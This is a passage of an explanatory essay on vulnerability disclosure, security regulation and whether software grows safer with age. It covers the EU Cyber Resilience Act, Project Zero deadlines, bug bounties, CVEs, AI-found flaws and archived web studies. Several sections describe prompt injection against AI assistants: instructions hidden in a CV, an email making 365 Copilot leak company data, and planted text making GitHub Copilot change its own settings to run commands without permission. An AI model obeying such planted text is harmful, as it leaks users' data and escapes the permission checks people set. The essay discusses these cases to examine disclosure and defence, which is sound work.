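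Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reprints the main duties. A product must reach the market with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, secure default settings and security appropriate to its risks. Manufacturers must also fix flaws during a support period, normally at least five years. Smart locks, baby monitors and connected toys face stricter checks before sale. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

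These duties start on 11 December 2027. They do not cover products sold before that date unless the maker substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. Reporting duties have applied to all products, old and new, since 11 September 2026. The portal for submitting reports opened the same day and is described in Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A maker that learns of attackers using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers were expected to report and fix flaws before the law required it.

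It is too early to say how well these laws work. The British law bans the default passwords that Mirai exploited, and makers had eight years to abandon them, so there is a fairly strong case that some needed a law. But a voluntary code, a standard and the Californian law came first, and some makers had already improved before 2024. The EU's product rules do not yet apply. Makers bear the cost of compliance first, and buyers will probably pay part of it through higher prices. The European Commission estimated the total cost of complying with its proposal at about €29 billion, far below the yearly losses it hoped to prevent.

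The next table gives the delay in each case. The starting dates are a matter of judgement, because specialists usually knew of a problem before a public incident proved it.

| Change | Problem known by | Common practice | Delay | Who paid most for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall on by default in Windows | 1988, the first major internet worm | 2004 | 16 years | Microsoft |
| Card data protection at large US merchants | 2000, CD Universe | about 2007 | 7 years | Merchants |
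| Encryption of most web traffic | 1995, when Netscape released SSL | between 2017 and 2020 | 22 to 25 years | Site owners and sponsors of free certificates |
| No shared default passwords on devices | 2004 at the latest, in the card standard | required in Britain from 2024 | at least 20 years | Device makers and their customers |

The payment card standard was the quickest, and it was backed by an organization that controlled payments and could impose monthly fines. It also had the narrowest aim, and its success was measured by paperwork, so the delays aren't directly comparable.

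### What the rules ask of AI products

The European Union's AI Act includes a security requirement that isn't in force yet. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against tampering with training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks that extract confidential information.

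A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act. A hidden instruction in a candidate's CV is an attempt to alter the tool's output, so Article 15 appears to cover prompt injection even though it doesn't use the term. An assistant that reads its owner's email is generally not high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply to it, although a successful attack on it could do more harm than one on the hiring tool.

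The EU AI Act requires protection to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but nobody has yet settled how often an attack may succeed before a system fails that test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in the provisions and calls for technical standards and benchmarks to connect the legal terms to what machine learning researchers measure.

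Those standards are late, and Article 15 has been delayed too. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble attributes the delay to missing standards and governments' failure to set up national authorities in time.

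Older systems also have an exemption. A recruitment tool on the market before December 2027 doesn't have to comply until its maker changes the design significantly. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. AI products change often, so most may not stay exempt for long, but a maker could have a reason to describe a large change as a small one.

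For many AI products the Cyber Resilience Act will matter sooner. It covers software sold in the EU, including AI assistant apps, and the remote services the apps need to work. A chatbot that exists only as a website probably falls outside it. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a company that learns criminals are using prompt injection against its app probably already has 24 hours to report it. From December 2027 the app must also be sold "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", which will be hard to show if nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. That duty depends on a risk assessment, which gives the company some leeway, and regulators have not yet decided a case. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets its requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity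 part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

ETSI has written the most detailed rules, though they are voluntary. Its specification TS 104 223, published in April 2025, sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems (ETSI, 2025). In December it adopted a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse. The standard builds on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The rules for connected devices also went from a British code to an ETSI standard, and some of them became law six years after the code. It is unclear whether the AI rules will become law too.

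ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to design systems to withstand attacks, test them before release and publish a way to report flaws. An AI system that connects to other systems must have only the permissions it needs to function. For example, an email assistant that only summarises messages should not be able to send them, which limits what an attacker gains by manipulating it.

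The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a CV, among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but none of the numbered requirements mentions it. One requirement covers threats that developers can't resolve, which currently include prompt injection. Developers must tell the organisations that run their systems about these threats, and those organisations must tell their users. The standard adds that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after all the protections are in place.

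A company can meet the standard while selling a product with a known weakness, as long as it discloses the weakness and has taken the other precautions. This is better than telling customers that the system cannot be wrong, as some banks did. But it leaves users partly responsible for protecting themselves, and a person who learns that an assistant may follow instructions from a malicious web page can do little except stop using the assistant.

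## How did reporting and fixing flaws become an obligation?

The European requirement to report an exploited flaw within 24 hours turned a custom into law. Researchers and software makers had argued over that custom since 1988, disagreeing about who should hear of a flaw first and how long its maker could keep it quiet.

### The Morris worm and the case for silence

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. It got into some machines through a buffer overflow and into others through a mail program's debugging feature, which suppliers had left on. By one guess, it disabled 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT worked out fixes within about a day, but many administrators had disconnected their machines for safety and couldn't receive the fixes.

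The Defense Department's research agency responded that month by paying Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center, which later issued the warnings about phf and cross-site scripting. Anyone who found a flaw could report it to one place. CERT passed the report to the maker and usually published an advisory once a fix existed, leaving out the details an attacker would need.

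Keeping flaws secret until a patch was ready suited software makers. Few users can repair a program themselves, so publishing the details before a patch exists mostly helps attackers. But makers with no deadline had little reason to hurry, and some flaws went unpublished for a long time even though attackers already knew about them. Administrators who had been told could at least have turned off the faulty service.

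In November 1993 Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list for people who wanted the details of security flaws. Its members practised full disclosure, publishing everything about a flaw, often with a working exploit. An exploit lets administrators check whether their machines are vulnerable and whether a patch works. It is also hard to dismiss, unlike the private report about SQL injection that Microsoft dismissed in 1998.

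Attackers also read the Bugtraq mailing list. In October 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre published an essay called "It's Time to End Information Anarchy", in which he blamed researchers who published exploits for giving worm writers instructions. Some attackers certainly could not have found the flaws on their own. But Microsoft released the Code Red patch before the worm appeared, and a skilled attacker can locate a flaw by comparing a program before and after its patch. Owners who had not installed the patch were therefore in danger whether or not researchers published exploits.

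### Deadlines

Most researchers settled on coordinated disclosure: they report a flaw privately and publish it after a fix or an agreed delay. The length of the delay was harder to settle. In 2000 rain.forest.puppy, who had published the SQL injection article, wrote RFPolicy, one of the first written sets of rules for disclosure. It gave a maker five working days to answer a report and let the two sides negotiate more time if the maker kept in touch. If the maker ignored the report, the researcher could publish the flaw. That October, CERT announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, with or without a patch.

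There is some independent evidence that publishing flaws leads software makers to fix them sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that a maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public.

In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's products and other companies'. The team gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that Google's researchers had previously let makers set the timetable for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

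Microsoft and Apple soon missed deadlines, and Google published their flaws. One maker's monthly patch was due only two days after the deadline. Project Zero then added a grace period, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported, and it has changed the rules several times since:

| Year | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Publish after a fix, or after 90 days without one | Make makers hurry |
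| 2015 | Allow up to 14 more days if a fix has a release date | Fit makers' patch schedules |
| 2020 | Publish at 90 days even if the fix came early | Allow time for thorough fixes and installation |
| 2021 | Allow 90 days for the fix, then 30 for users to install it | Reward early fixes |
| 2025 | Announce within a week that a report exists, without details | Warn companies that build on the faulty product |
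| 2026 | Publish at 90 days, fixed or not, falling to 60 and then 30 | Keep up with AI-assisted attackers |

By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of the 2,131 flaws Project Zero had reported within its deadlines, and the team had published 95 without a patch. One vendor responded 40 percent faster than before, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Project Zero's own figures, and other things changed over those years, so the deadlines may not explain all of the improvement. Some vendors also put Project Zero's reports ahead of others because only its reports came with a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people found.

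In response to the objection that its reports help attackers, Project Zero argues that a typical report describes only one step of an attack, and that anyone able to build the remaining steps could probably have found another way in. This argument is plausible for phones and browsers, where an attacker usually needs several flaws at once, but weaker for something like SQL injection, where a single flaw is enough.

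If a maker refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details immediately. A maker that doesn't consider something a security problem has no grounds for asking researchers to keep it secret.

### Paying for reports

In October 1995 Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its test browser, and that December it paid Scott Weston $1,000 through this programme. Few companies copied the programme for years. Mozilla began paying $500 a flaw in 2004. The Zero Day Initiative, which began in 2005, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the products' makers, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). For many years makers had 120 days to respond. In 2022 the initiative cut this to as little as 30 days where an earlier patch had failed, partly because it was paying for the same flaws repeatedly.

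Researchers argued that they should be paid because they were doing skilled work that makers would otherwise have to buy. Charlie Miller, who had broken into the first iPhone, joined two colleagues in 2009 in declaring "no more free bugs". Google started paying for flaws in its browser in 2010, and Microsoft, which had resisted paying, followed in 2013.

Bounties also encourage secrecy, because most programmes pay only researchers who keep a flaw private until the maker agrees to publish it. Without a deadline, this can give the maker control of the timetable again. Google now limits this secrecy. Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*, its main programme will publish reports submitted since 1 December 2026 that earned $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix.

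### CVE numbers

In the 1990s two security products could have different names for the same flaw, so a customer couldn't tell whether the products had found one problem or two. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, began giving each publicly known flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number.

CVE-2026-92392, for example, refers to a flaw in curl, a free tool that many programs use to transfer data. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* reports that the flaw affects versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0 and that version 8.23.0 fixes it. An administrator running version 8.20 can look up the number, install the update and record the flaw as fixed. Software can do the same across thousands of machines, and a customer can use the number to ask a supplier whether it has dealt with the flaw.

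All this depends on a flaw being present in particular versions and absent from another. MITRE will assign a number to a flaw that has no patch yet, but the record is then of limited use because administrators can't tell when the problem is over.

### Reports about AI systems

An AI assistant often runs on its maker's servers, so customers don't choose its version. An instruction hidden in text the assistant reads may work on some attempts and fail on others. If the maker blocks one wording, another may work, because the model still can't reliably separate its user's instructions from the text it reads.

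Some prompt injection flaws have nevertheless received CVE numbers. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a critical flaw that let an email make its 365 Copilot assistant leak company data. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. CVE-2025-53773, published that August, affected GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Planted text could make the assistant change its own settings so that it ran commands without asking permission. Microsoft could fix this as it would any other fault, by restricting what the assistant could change, although planted text could still mislead the model.

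Makers have handled other reports less formally. The Register reported in April 2026 that AI vendors had paid researchers for prompt injection reports and then changed only their documentation. A warning may be the right response if a tool is safe with trusted material but customers have been using it on strangers' contributions. However, people who installed the tool earlier are unlikely to reread the documentation, and without a CVE number their security software won't alert them.

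Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes how the makers of five coding assistants handled similar reports in 2026. The firm Forever Security had found that web pages or files could reach parts of the computer that a browser should protect.

| Product | Maker's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop (Anthropic) | Declined Forever's report of 23 July, accepted another firm's a day later |
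| VS Code (Microsoft) | Declined; no fix by 29 October |
| Codex (OpenAI) | No reply to a report of 27 July; no fix by 29 October |
| Cursor | Fixed within three weeks, without replying |
| GitHub Copilot | Fixed before Forever had reported it |

Anthropic and Microsoft declined because their products ask developers whether they trust a project before opening it. In their view, a developer who trusts a malicious project has let it in. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". The Android studies support Weizman, since few users paid attention to permission requests. Anthropic gave opposite answers to two reports on consecutive days, which may reflect differences between the reports but also suggests that the company had no settled rule.

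Forever published its findings. By contrast, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, doesn't name the browsers with AI agents that it covers, so readers can't tell whether their own is one of them. The makers of those browsers declined coordinated disclosure.

The security blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that private reporting is the wrong model for most prompt injections, because blocking one prompt protects almost nobody and calling the problem fixed makes customers feel safer than they are. It proposes treating successful prompts like malware, which researchers share publicly as soon as they can without reporting each new variant to Microsoft or Apple. It would keep private disclosure for flaws in a product's design, such as a missing limit on what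 an agent can do.

This is a sensible distinction. By that standard, Microsoft was right to number the Copilot settings flaw, and the reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined deserved proper consideration, because they concerned missing limits. The malware comparison supports AI makers less than it seems to, because phone makers reduced the damage from malware by isolating apps. Publishing a prompt also differs from publishing a malware sample's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file without containing it, because a prompt that works on one company's model may work on another's the same day.

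*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that violate a policy on safety, security or other harms, so a report doesn't need to identify a faulty line of code or a patch. Researchers would use a standard form that includes how severe and how common the behaviour is. AI companies would accept reports on a wide range of harms and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A central body would pass on reports of flaws that affect several companies' models.

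The last idea has a precursor in Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, which proposed that model developers disclose significant risks to one another. Longpre and colleagues would also include outside researchers and the companies that build products on the models. Their definition would cover the probabilistic failures that fit CVE records badly, but it would also bring in many more reports to review.

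### When AI finds the flaws

The 90-day deadline made sense when a flaw was likely to stay secret for 90 days. In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw to an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Google's reward programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that increase may come from more reports overall, but each duplicate means that at least two people found the same flaw.

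Suppose attackers have a chance r of finding a particular flaw in any month. The chance that they find it within t months is:

```
1 − (1 − r)^t
```

If a secret flaw has a 1 percent chance of reaching attackers each month, it has a 3 percent chance of reaching them within three months. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, the three-month chance is 49 percent, and a one-month deadline would cut it to 20 percent. That reduction depends on the maker finishing the fix within the month, because publication at the deadline reveals the flaw to everyone, whether or not it has been fixed.

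Makers raised this worry with Project Zero, so its deadline falls in stages, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic is moving faster, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, covering flaws that Claude models find and Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Makers working on a fix can get 14 more days. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no default deadline, on the grounds that harder flaws may need longer collaboration.

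The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, will "burn out and give up". But evidence from GNOME, a free desktop system, gives some support to the 30-day limit. Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* (2026) reports that its maintainers usually fixed a flaw either within three weeks or not at all before the 90-day deadline, so keeping flaws secret for the last two months achieved very little.

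The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Anthropic, which began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent of the reported flaws had been fixed. The figures come from an analysis by VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data.

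Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes on its own dashboard, 629 out of 5,087 reported flaws, or about one in eight. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while the 217 are only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, but it's too early to compare it with Project Zero's 95.5 percent because more than 60 percent of the ledger's entries had appeared in the previous two months. Some flaws had already passed the 90-day deadline, however, and Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on the serious ones.

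Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about a sixth of the total. The curl project published 34 reports from one batch of Anthropic's findings. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck links that batch to a new scanner whose findings can go to maintainers without a human check, so the batch doesn't disprove the 94.2 percent figure, but it does show that maintainers have to check the findings when the finder doesn't.

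Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, was receiving about ten new vulnerability reports a day in October 2026. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October the project would handle low- and medium-severity reports in public and keep only the serious ones private. He hoped that more people would help with the work, and accepted that attackers would get slightly more time to use the minor flaws. The project can't ignore these flaws, because if it refuses a CVE number for a genuine one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue the number.

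Norms about fixing flaws developed largely in disputes with companies such as Microsoft, which sold their products and could afford to repair them. Curl's maintainers give their software away, often to those same companies. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but a maintainer still has to understand each report and test the repair, so it is reasonable to expect more from whoever sends reports in bulk. Anthropic accepts part of this in its policy, which promises human-reviewed reports, a suggested patch where possible and a pace the project can manage, but the promise of review doesn't cover the scanner. In June 2026, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared security response team for important open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse (2026)*.

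GNOME's security work had depended largely on Michael Catanzaro, who had tracked its reports since 2020. He decided to take no new reports after 1 November 2026, and GNOME had not found a replacement when it announced its 30-day deadline.

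## Do platforms become safer as they age?

A platform becomes safer with age only if people remove flaws faster than they add them. Each repair leaves attackers one flaw fewer to find, but platforms keep growing, and new code brings new flaws. The web has the longest record for testing whether this happens, because the Internet Archive has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and researchers can still attack the copies.

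### Twenty years of archived pages

Stock and colleagues took a list of the 500 most important sites for each year from 1997 to 2016, opened the archived home pages and followed the links one level down. The archive lacked some sites, so they had about 420 a year on average, and 659,710 documents in all. The programs that ran on the old servers have mostly disappeared, so the researchers could test only the code that a site sends to the browser. That meant looking for cross-site scripting of the kind Amit Klein described in 2005, where the page's own script runs the attacker's text. They tested for it in three steps:

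1. A modified browser opened the archived page and tracked any data an attacker could control, such as part of the page's address.
2. If that data reached a function that can run code, a program wrote a new address designed to exploit it.
3. The browser visited the new address. If the planted script ran, the site was vulnerable.

Some attacks needed an address the archive had not saved, so the researchers manually checked one suspicious piece of code from each site without a confirmed flaw. They found a real flaw in 142 of the 427 cases.

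The share of vulnerable sites rose from 2003, as sites began doing more work in the browser. It stayed between 12 and 14 percent from 2007 to 2012 and was about 8 percent in 2016. With about 420 sites in each year's list, the number of vulnerable sites fell from roughly 55 to 34. Because these counts are small and the list changed every year, chance and a different mix of sites may explain part of the drop.

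Over the same years the sites became much more complicated. By 2016 the average outside script file contained more than 900 statements, and the average site loaded scripts from almost 12 other domains, about twice as many as in 2011. Developers were therefore probably making fewer mistakes per line of code. But Stock and colleagues conclude that growing awareness at best balanced the growing complexity. Their view makes sense for visitors, who are exposed to all of a site's code however carefully its developers wrote each line.

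Developers also repeated old mistakes with new features. Flash, a system for animations and games, let a site decide which other sites could read its data, and some sites allowed everyone. That problem shrank as people stopped using Flash. Meanwhile, browsers had begun to let pages from different sites send each other messages. A page that receives a message should check who sent it, but browsers don't enforce this, and developers again left out an optional protection. In 2016, 48 percent of the sites received such messages, and more than half of those had at least one script that skipped the check. Skipping it is often harmless (an earlier study found a real vulnerability in only 13 of 136 such scripts).

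These figures are lower bounds. The researchers did not examine pages behind a login, and they tested with Chrome, which blocks some attacks that worked in Internet Explorer. The sample also covers only leading sites, which can afford security staff.

### Who adopts protections, and how well

In 2008 the security researcher Jeremiah Grossman showed that a trick called clickjacking could give an attacker access to a victim's camera and microphone. The attacker builds a page with a game and places another site over it in an invisible frame. The victim thinks she is clicking on the game but is pressing a button on the hidden site. Within months, Internet Explorer and Firefox supported X-Frame-Options, a line that a server adds to its replies to stop other sites from framing its pages.

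Stock and colleagues found this line on 20 percent of leading sites within two years of all three major browsers supporting it, and on over 40 percent within four. Content Security Policy, which lets a site specify which scripts the browser may run, had reached only about 10 percent after four years. It protects against a more serious attack but takes much more work to adopt. By default it blocks any script written directly into a page, so developers often have to rewrite their pages, and they must list every outside source they rely on.

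Sites that adopted a protection early were unusually safe. In the first two years measured, no site with framing protection had a cross-site scripting flaw, and neither did any site with HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections. As more sites adopted these protections, the adopters became about as vulnerable as other sites. Neither protection prevents cross-site scripting, so the early adopters were probably more careful in general, and later ones may have been following a checklist.

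No site with a Content Security Policy had the flaw. The policy itself can't be the reason, because the archive stored these settings under altered names, so the test browser ignored them. Sites with HTTP-only cookies were slightly more likely than average to be vulnerable, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

Two newer surveys cover far more sites. In one, *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) requested the home pages of the million most popular sites and got answers from 819,002. The table compares those results with results for the leading sites of 2016.

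| Protection | Work for the site | Leading sites, 2016 | Top million sites, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing protection (X-Frame-Options) | One line in the server's settings | 53% | 40% |
| Encrypted connections only (HSTS) | One line, once every page uses HTTPS | almost 30% | 31% |
| Content Security Policy | A list of permitted sources, and often new pages | about 10% | 21% |

The columns describe different groups of sites, so the table doesn't show that framing protection declined. Some sites now block framing through their Content Security Policy instead, and counting them could raise the 2026 figure to as much as 50 percent. Even so, at least half of these sites lack a one-line protection that browsers have supported since 2010.

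Use of Content Security Policy has grown the most, from 1,365 sites in 2015 to 170,057. But 46.8 percent of the policies contain a setting that allows scripts written directly into the page, which removes much of the protection. *Security*, a chapter in HTTP Archive's 2025 survey of the web, reports 92 percent because it counts only policies that restrict scripts, and many of the others deal only with framing or encryption. Both figures overstate the problem a little, since browsers ignore the weak setting when a policy also contains certain stronger ones. Helme runs a company that sells tools for managing these policies, so he has a reason to stress their faults, but HTTP Archive also found that the weak setting is common.

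Helme also found 163,114 sites sending an instruction for a cross-site scripting filter that browsers have removed. Use of the instruction has almost quadrupled since 2015, which suggests that many site owners copy security settings without checking what they do.

A hosting company can change practice much faster than individual site owners do. In 2020, about 12,000 sites used a feature that makes browsers report failed connections. By 2026, about 289,000 did, and 97 percent of them sent the reports to Cloudflare, which had switched the feature on for its customers. Cloudflare delivers pages for more than 40 percent of the sites that responded. The feature does little for security, but Cloudflare could spread a protective setting in the same way.

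### Has SQL injection gone away?

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in December 2025 that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He gives no figures, and other evidence seems to contradict him.

On 25 March 2024 CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the FBI urged software makers to eliminate SQL injection flaws, complaining that they still shipped them after two decades of published remedies. The agencies were responding to attacks on MOVEit, a program that organisations use to send large files. In 2023 the criminal gang Clop used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit to steal data from thousands of organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws*, Clop may have made as much as $100 million.

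SQL injection also ranks second, behind cross-site scripting, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE ranks weaknesses by the number of CVE records for each and the average severity of those records. The 2025 list drew on 39,080 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

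Both accounts can be true because they count different things. CVE numbers mostly go to flaws in products that many people install. An SQL injection flaw in a bakery's own website is unlikely to get one, so the list can't show whether such websites have improved. The list also doesn't weight flaws by how widely a product is used, so a flaw in an add-on that ten sites use can count for as much as the flaw in MOVEit.

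David C is probably right about ordinary websites. Most developers now build on ready-made frameworks that send parameterised queries for them, so a developer who has never heard of SQL injection will usually avoid it. But the flaw can still do great harm where it remains, because one product can hold the data of thousands of organisations. Attackers seem to use it less than its rank on MITRE's list suggests. The list links SQL injection to four flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and links 20 to a similar weakness, in which a visitor's text becomes an operating system command, as it did in the phf script of 1996.

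The decline of SQL injection is therefore poor evidence that platforms become safer on their own. The remedy was available in 1998, and the flaw became less common after framework makers built that remedy into their tools. In products whose makers still write their own queries carelessly, such as MOVEit, the flaw is as dangerous as it was in 1998. After MITRE published its 2025 list, *Four of those 'continuing to appear' CWEs contributed to 36 CVEs*, a message on the mailing list of the list's board, asked at what point shipping such well-known weaknesses becomes negligence. The writer had earlier predicted that makers would repeat these mistakes.

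### What happens to old code

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing flaws makes old software safer. He could not rule out from his data that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they do, the program has so many flaws that removing a few hundred makes no noticeable difference, and publishing them may help attackers more than it helps users.

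Two years later, *Milk or Wine* by Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They chose it because if OpenBSD did not become more secure with age, other systems probably would not either. They traced each of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the first version studied, from May 1998. Old code contained flaws roughly in proportion to its size, since at least 61 percent of the code in the last version had not changed since 1998, and it contained 62 percent of the flaws. People took more than two and a half years to report the first half of those 87, and this is a minimum because others may still have been hidden.

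Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that the average gap between reports grew from about 20 days at the start to 42 at the end. It also estimated that about a third of the flaws from 1998 were still undiscovered after seven and a half years, even though the team cared about security more than most.

The study's main weakness is that nobody knows how hard people were looking for flaws. If researchers lost interest in OpenBSD after 2002, reports would have fallen without the system becoming any safer. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this. They also point out that the count understates the improvement in security, because it doesn't reflect protections that OpenBSD's developers had added to make the remaining flaws less harmful.

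*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, but newer code was not necessarily more secure. A platform with a stable core can therefore improve while one that keeps replacing its code does not. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, published in XRDS, compared many projects and found no general rise or fall in security bugs from version to version, though some projects had strong trends in one direction or the other.

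A low count of known vulnerabilities can be misleading, as it was for OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use for encryption. In 2014, when OpenSSL was about 16 years old, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. Companies then paid for more developers, and by the end of 2016 the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, so its count rose while people were repairing it. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful measure of a project's security, because a small number may only mean that nobody has looked.

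### The quiet period after a release

Ordinary bugs turn up fastest just after a release, when thousands of users first try the program. Security flaws did not follow this pattern in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010), which checked 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and several kinds of server software.

One study of 700 software releases compared the time from release to the first published exploitable flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. In 431 releases, or 62 percent, the first wait was longer, which the researchers call a honeymoon. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days.

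If people found flaws at a steady random rate, about half of the releases would have a honeymoon by chance, and if they found the easy ones first, fewer than half would. The 62 percent result is therefore a moderate effect. The share also ranged from 49 percent in 2004 to 71 percent in 2002, and releases of the same program are not independent cases. But an overall share above half is the opposite of what one would expect if new software were easiest to attack.

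Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period to attackers' unfamiliarity with the program. An attacker has to learn how it works, and once somebody has found one flaw, the same tools and knowledge make the next one easier to find. Their evidence on old code supports this. In 77 percent of cases, the first flaw found in a new release was also present in earlier versions. Flaws introduced in the new release took longer to find. In about a fifth of cases, the maker released the new version with a flaw that was already public.

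Eighteen days after the first iPhone went on sale, researchers reported a way to take it over, but the phone was famous and many people were eager to break into it. A less famous platform might go for months without a reported flaw, and its maker could easily mistake this for good security.

The quiet period also complicates the usual evidence that Microsoft's new development rules worked. Microsoft reported 66 vulnerabilities in the first year of Windows Vista, which it built under the rules, against 119 in the older Windows XP, a 45 percent reduction. But XP had by then been out for about six years, and attackers knew it well. In its own first year, XP had only 28. Comparing the two first years is unfair to Vista, however, because far more people were searching for flaws in 2007 than in 2002. We can't tell from either comparison how much the rules helped. According to Clark and colleagues,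 61 percent of Vista's vulnerabilities had come from earlier versions of Windows, so Microsoft was applying its new rules to code that already contained many mistakes.

Clark and colleagues therefore think that programmers should be more wary of reusing code. This conflicts less with the OpenBSD results than it seems to, because attackers can know old code well and still find fewer flaws in it each year, as long as somebody is repairing it.

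### How long would it take to find the bugs?

Anderson's example of a million bugs, each of which turns up about once in a billion hours of testing, also shows how slowly repair works when people remove bugs one at a time. The share of the bugs that a tester finds in T hours is:

```
1 − e^(−T / 1,000,000,000)
```

In Anderson's example, an attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and a defender for 10 million. The defender finds 1 percent of the bugs in the first year. Anderson mistakenly gives this figure as 10 percent and says the defender will find the attacker's first bug after ten years. With the correct figure, the defender's chance of having found it by then is only about one in ten.

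The same formula gives the defender's progress if the pace stays the same and every bug gets a repair as soon as somebody finds it:

| Defender's testing | Time needed | Share of bugs found | Attacker's work for each new bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | 1 year | 1% | 1,010 hours |
| 100 million hours | 10 years | 9.5% | 1,105 hours |
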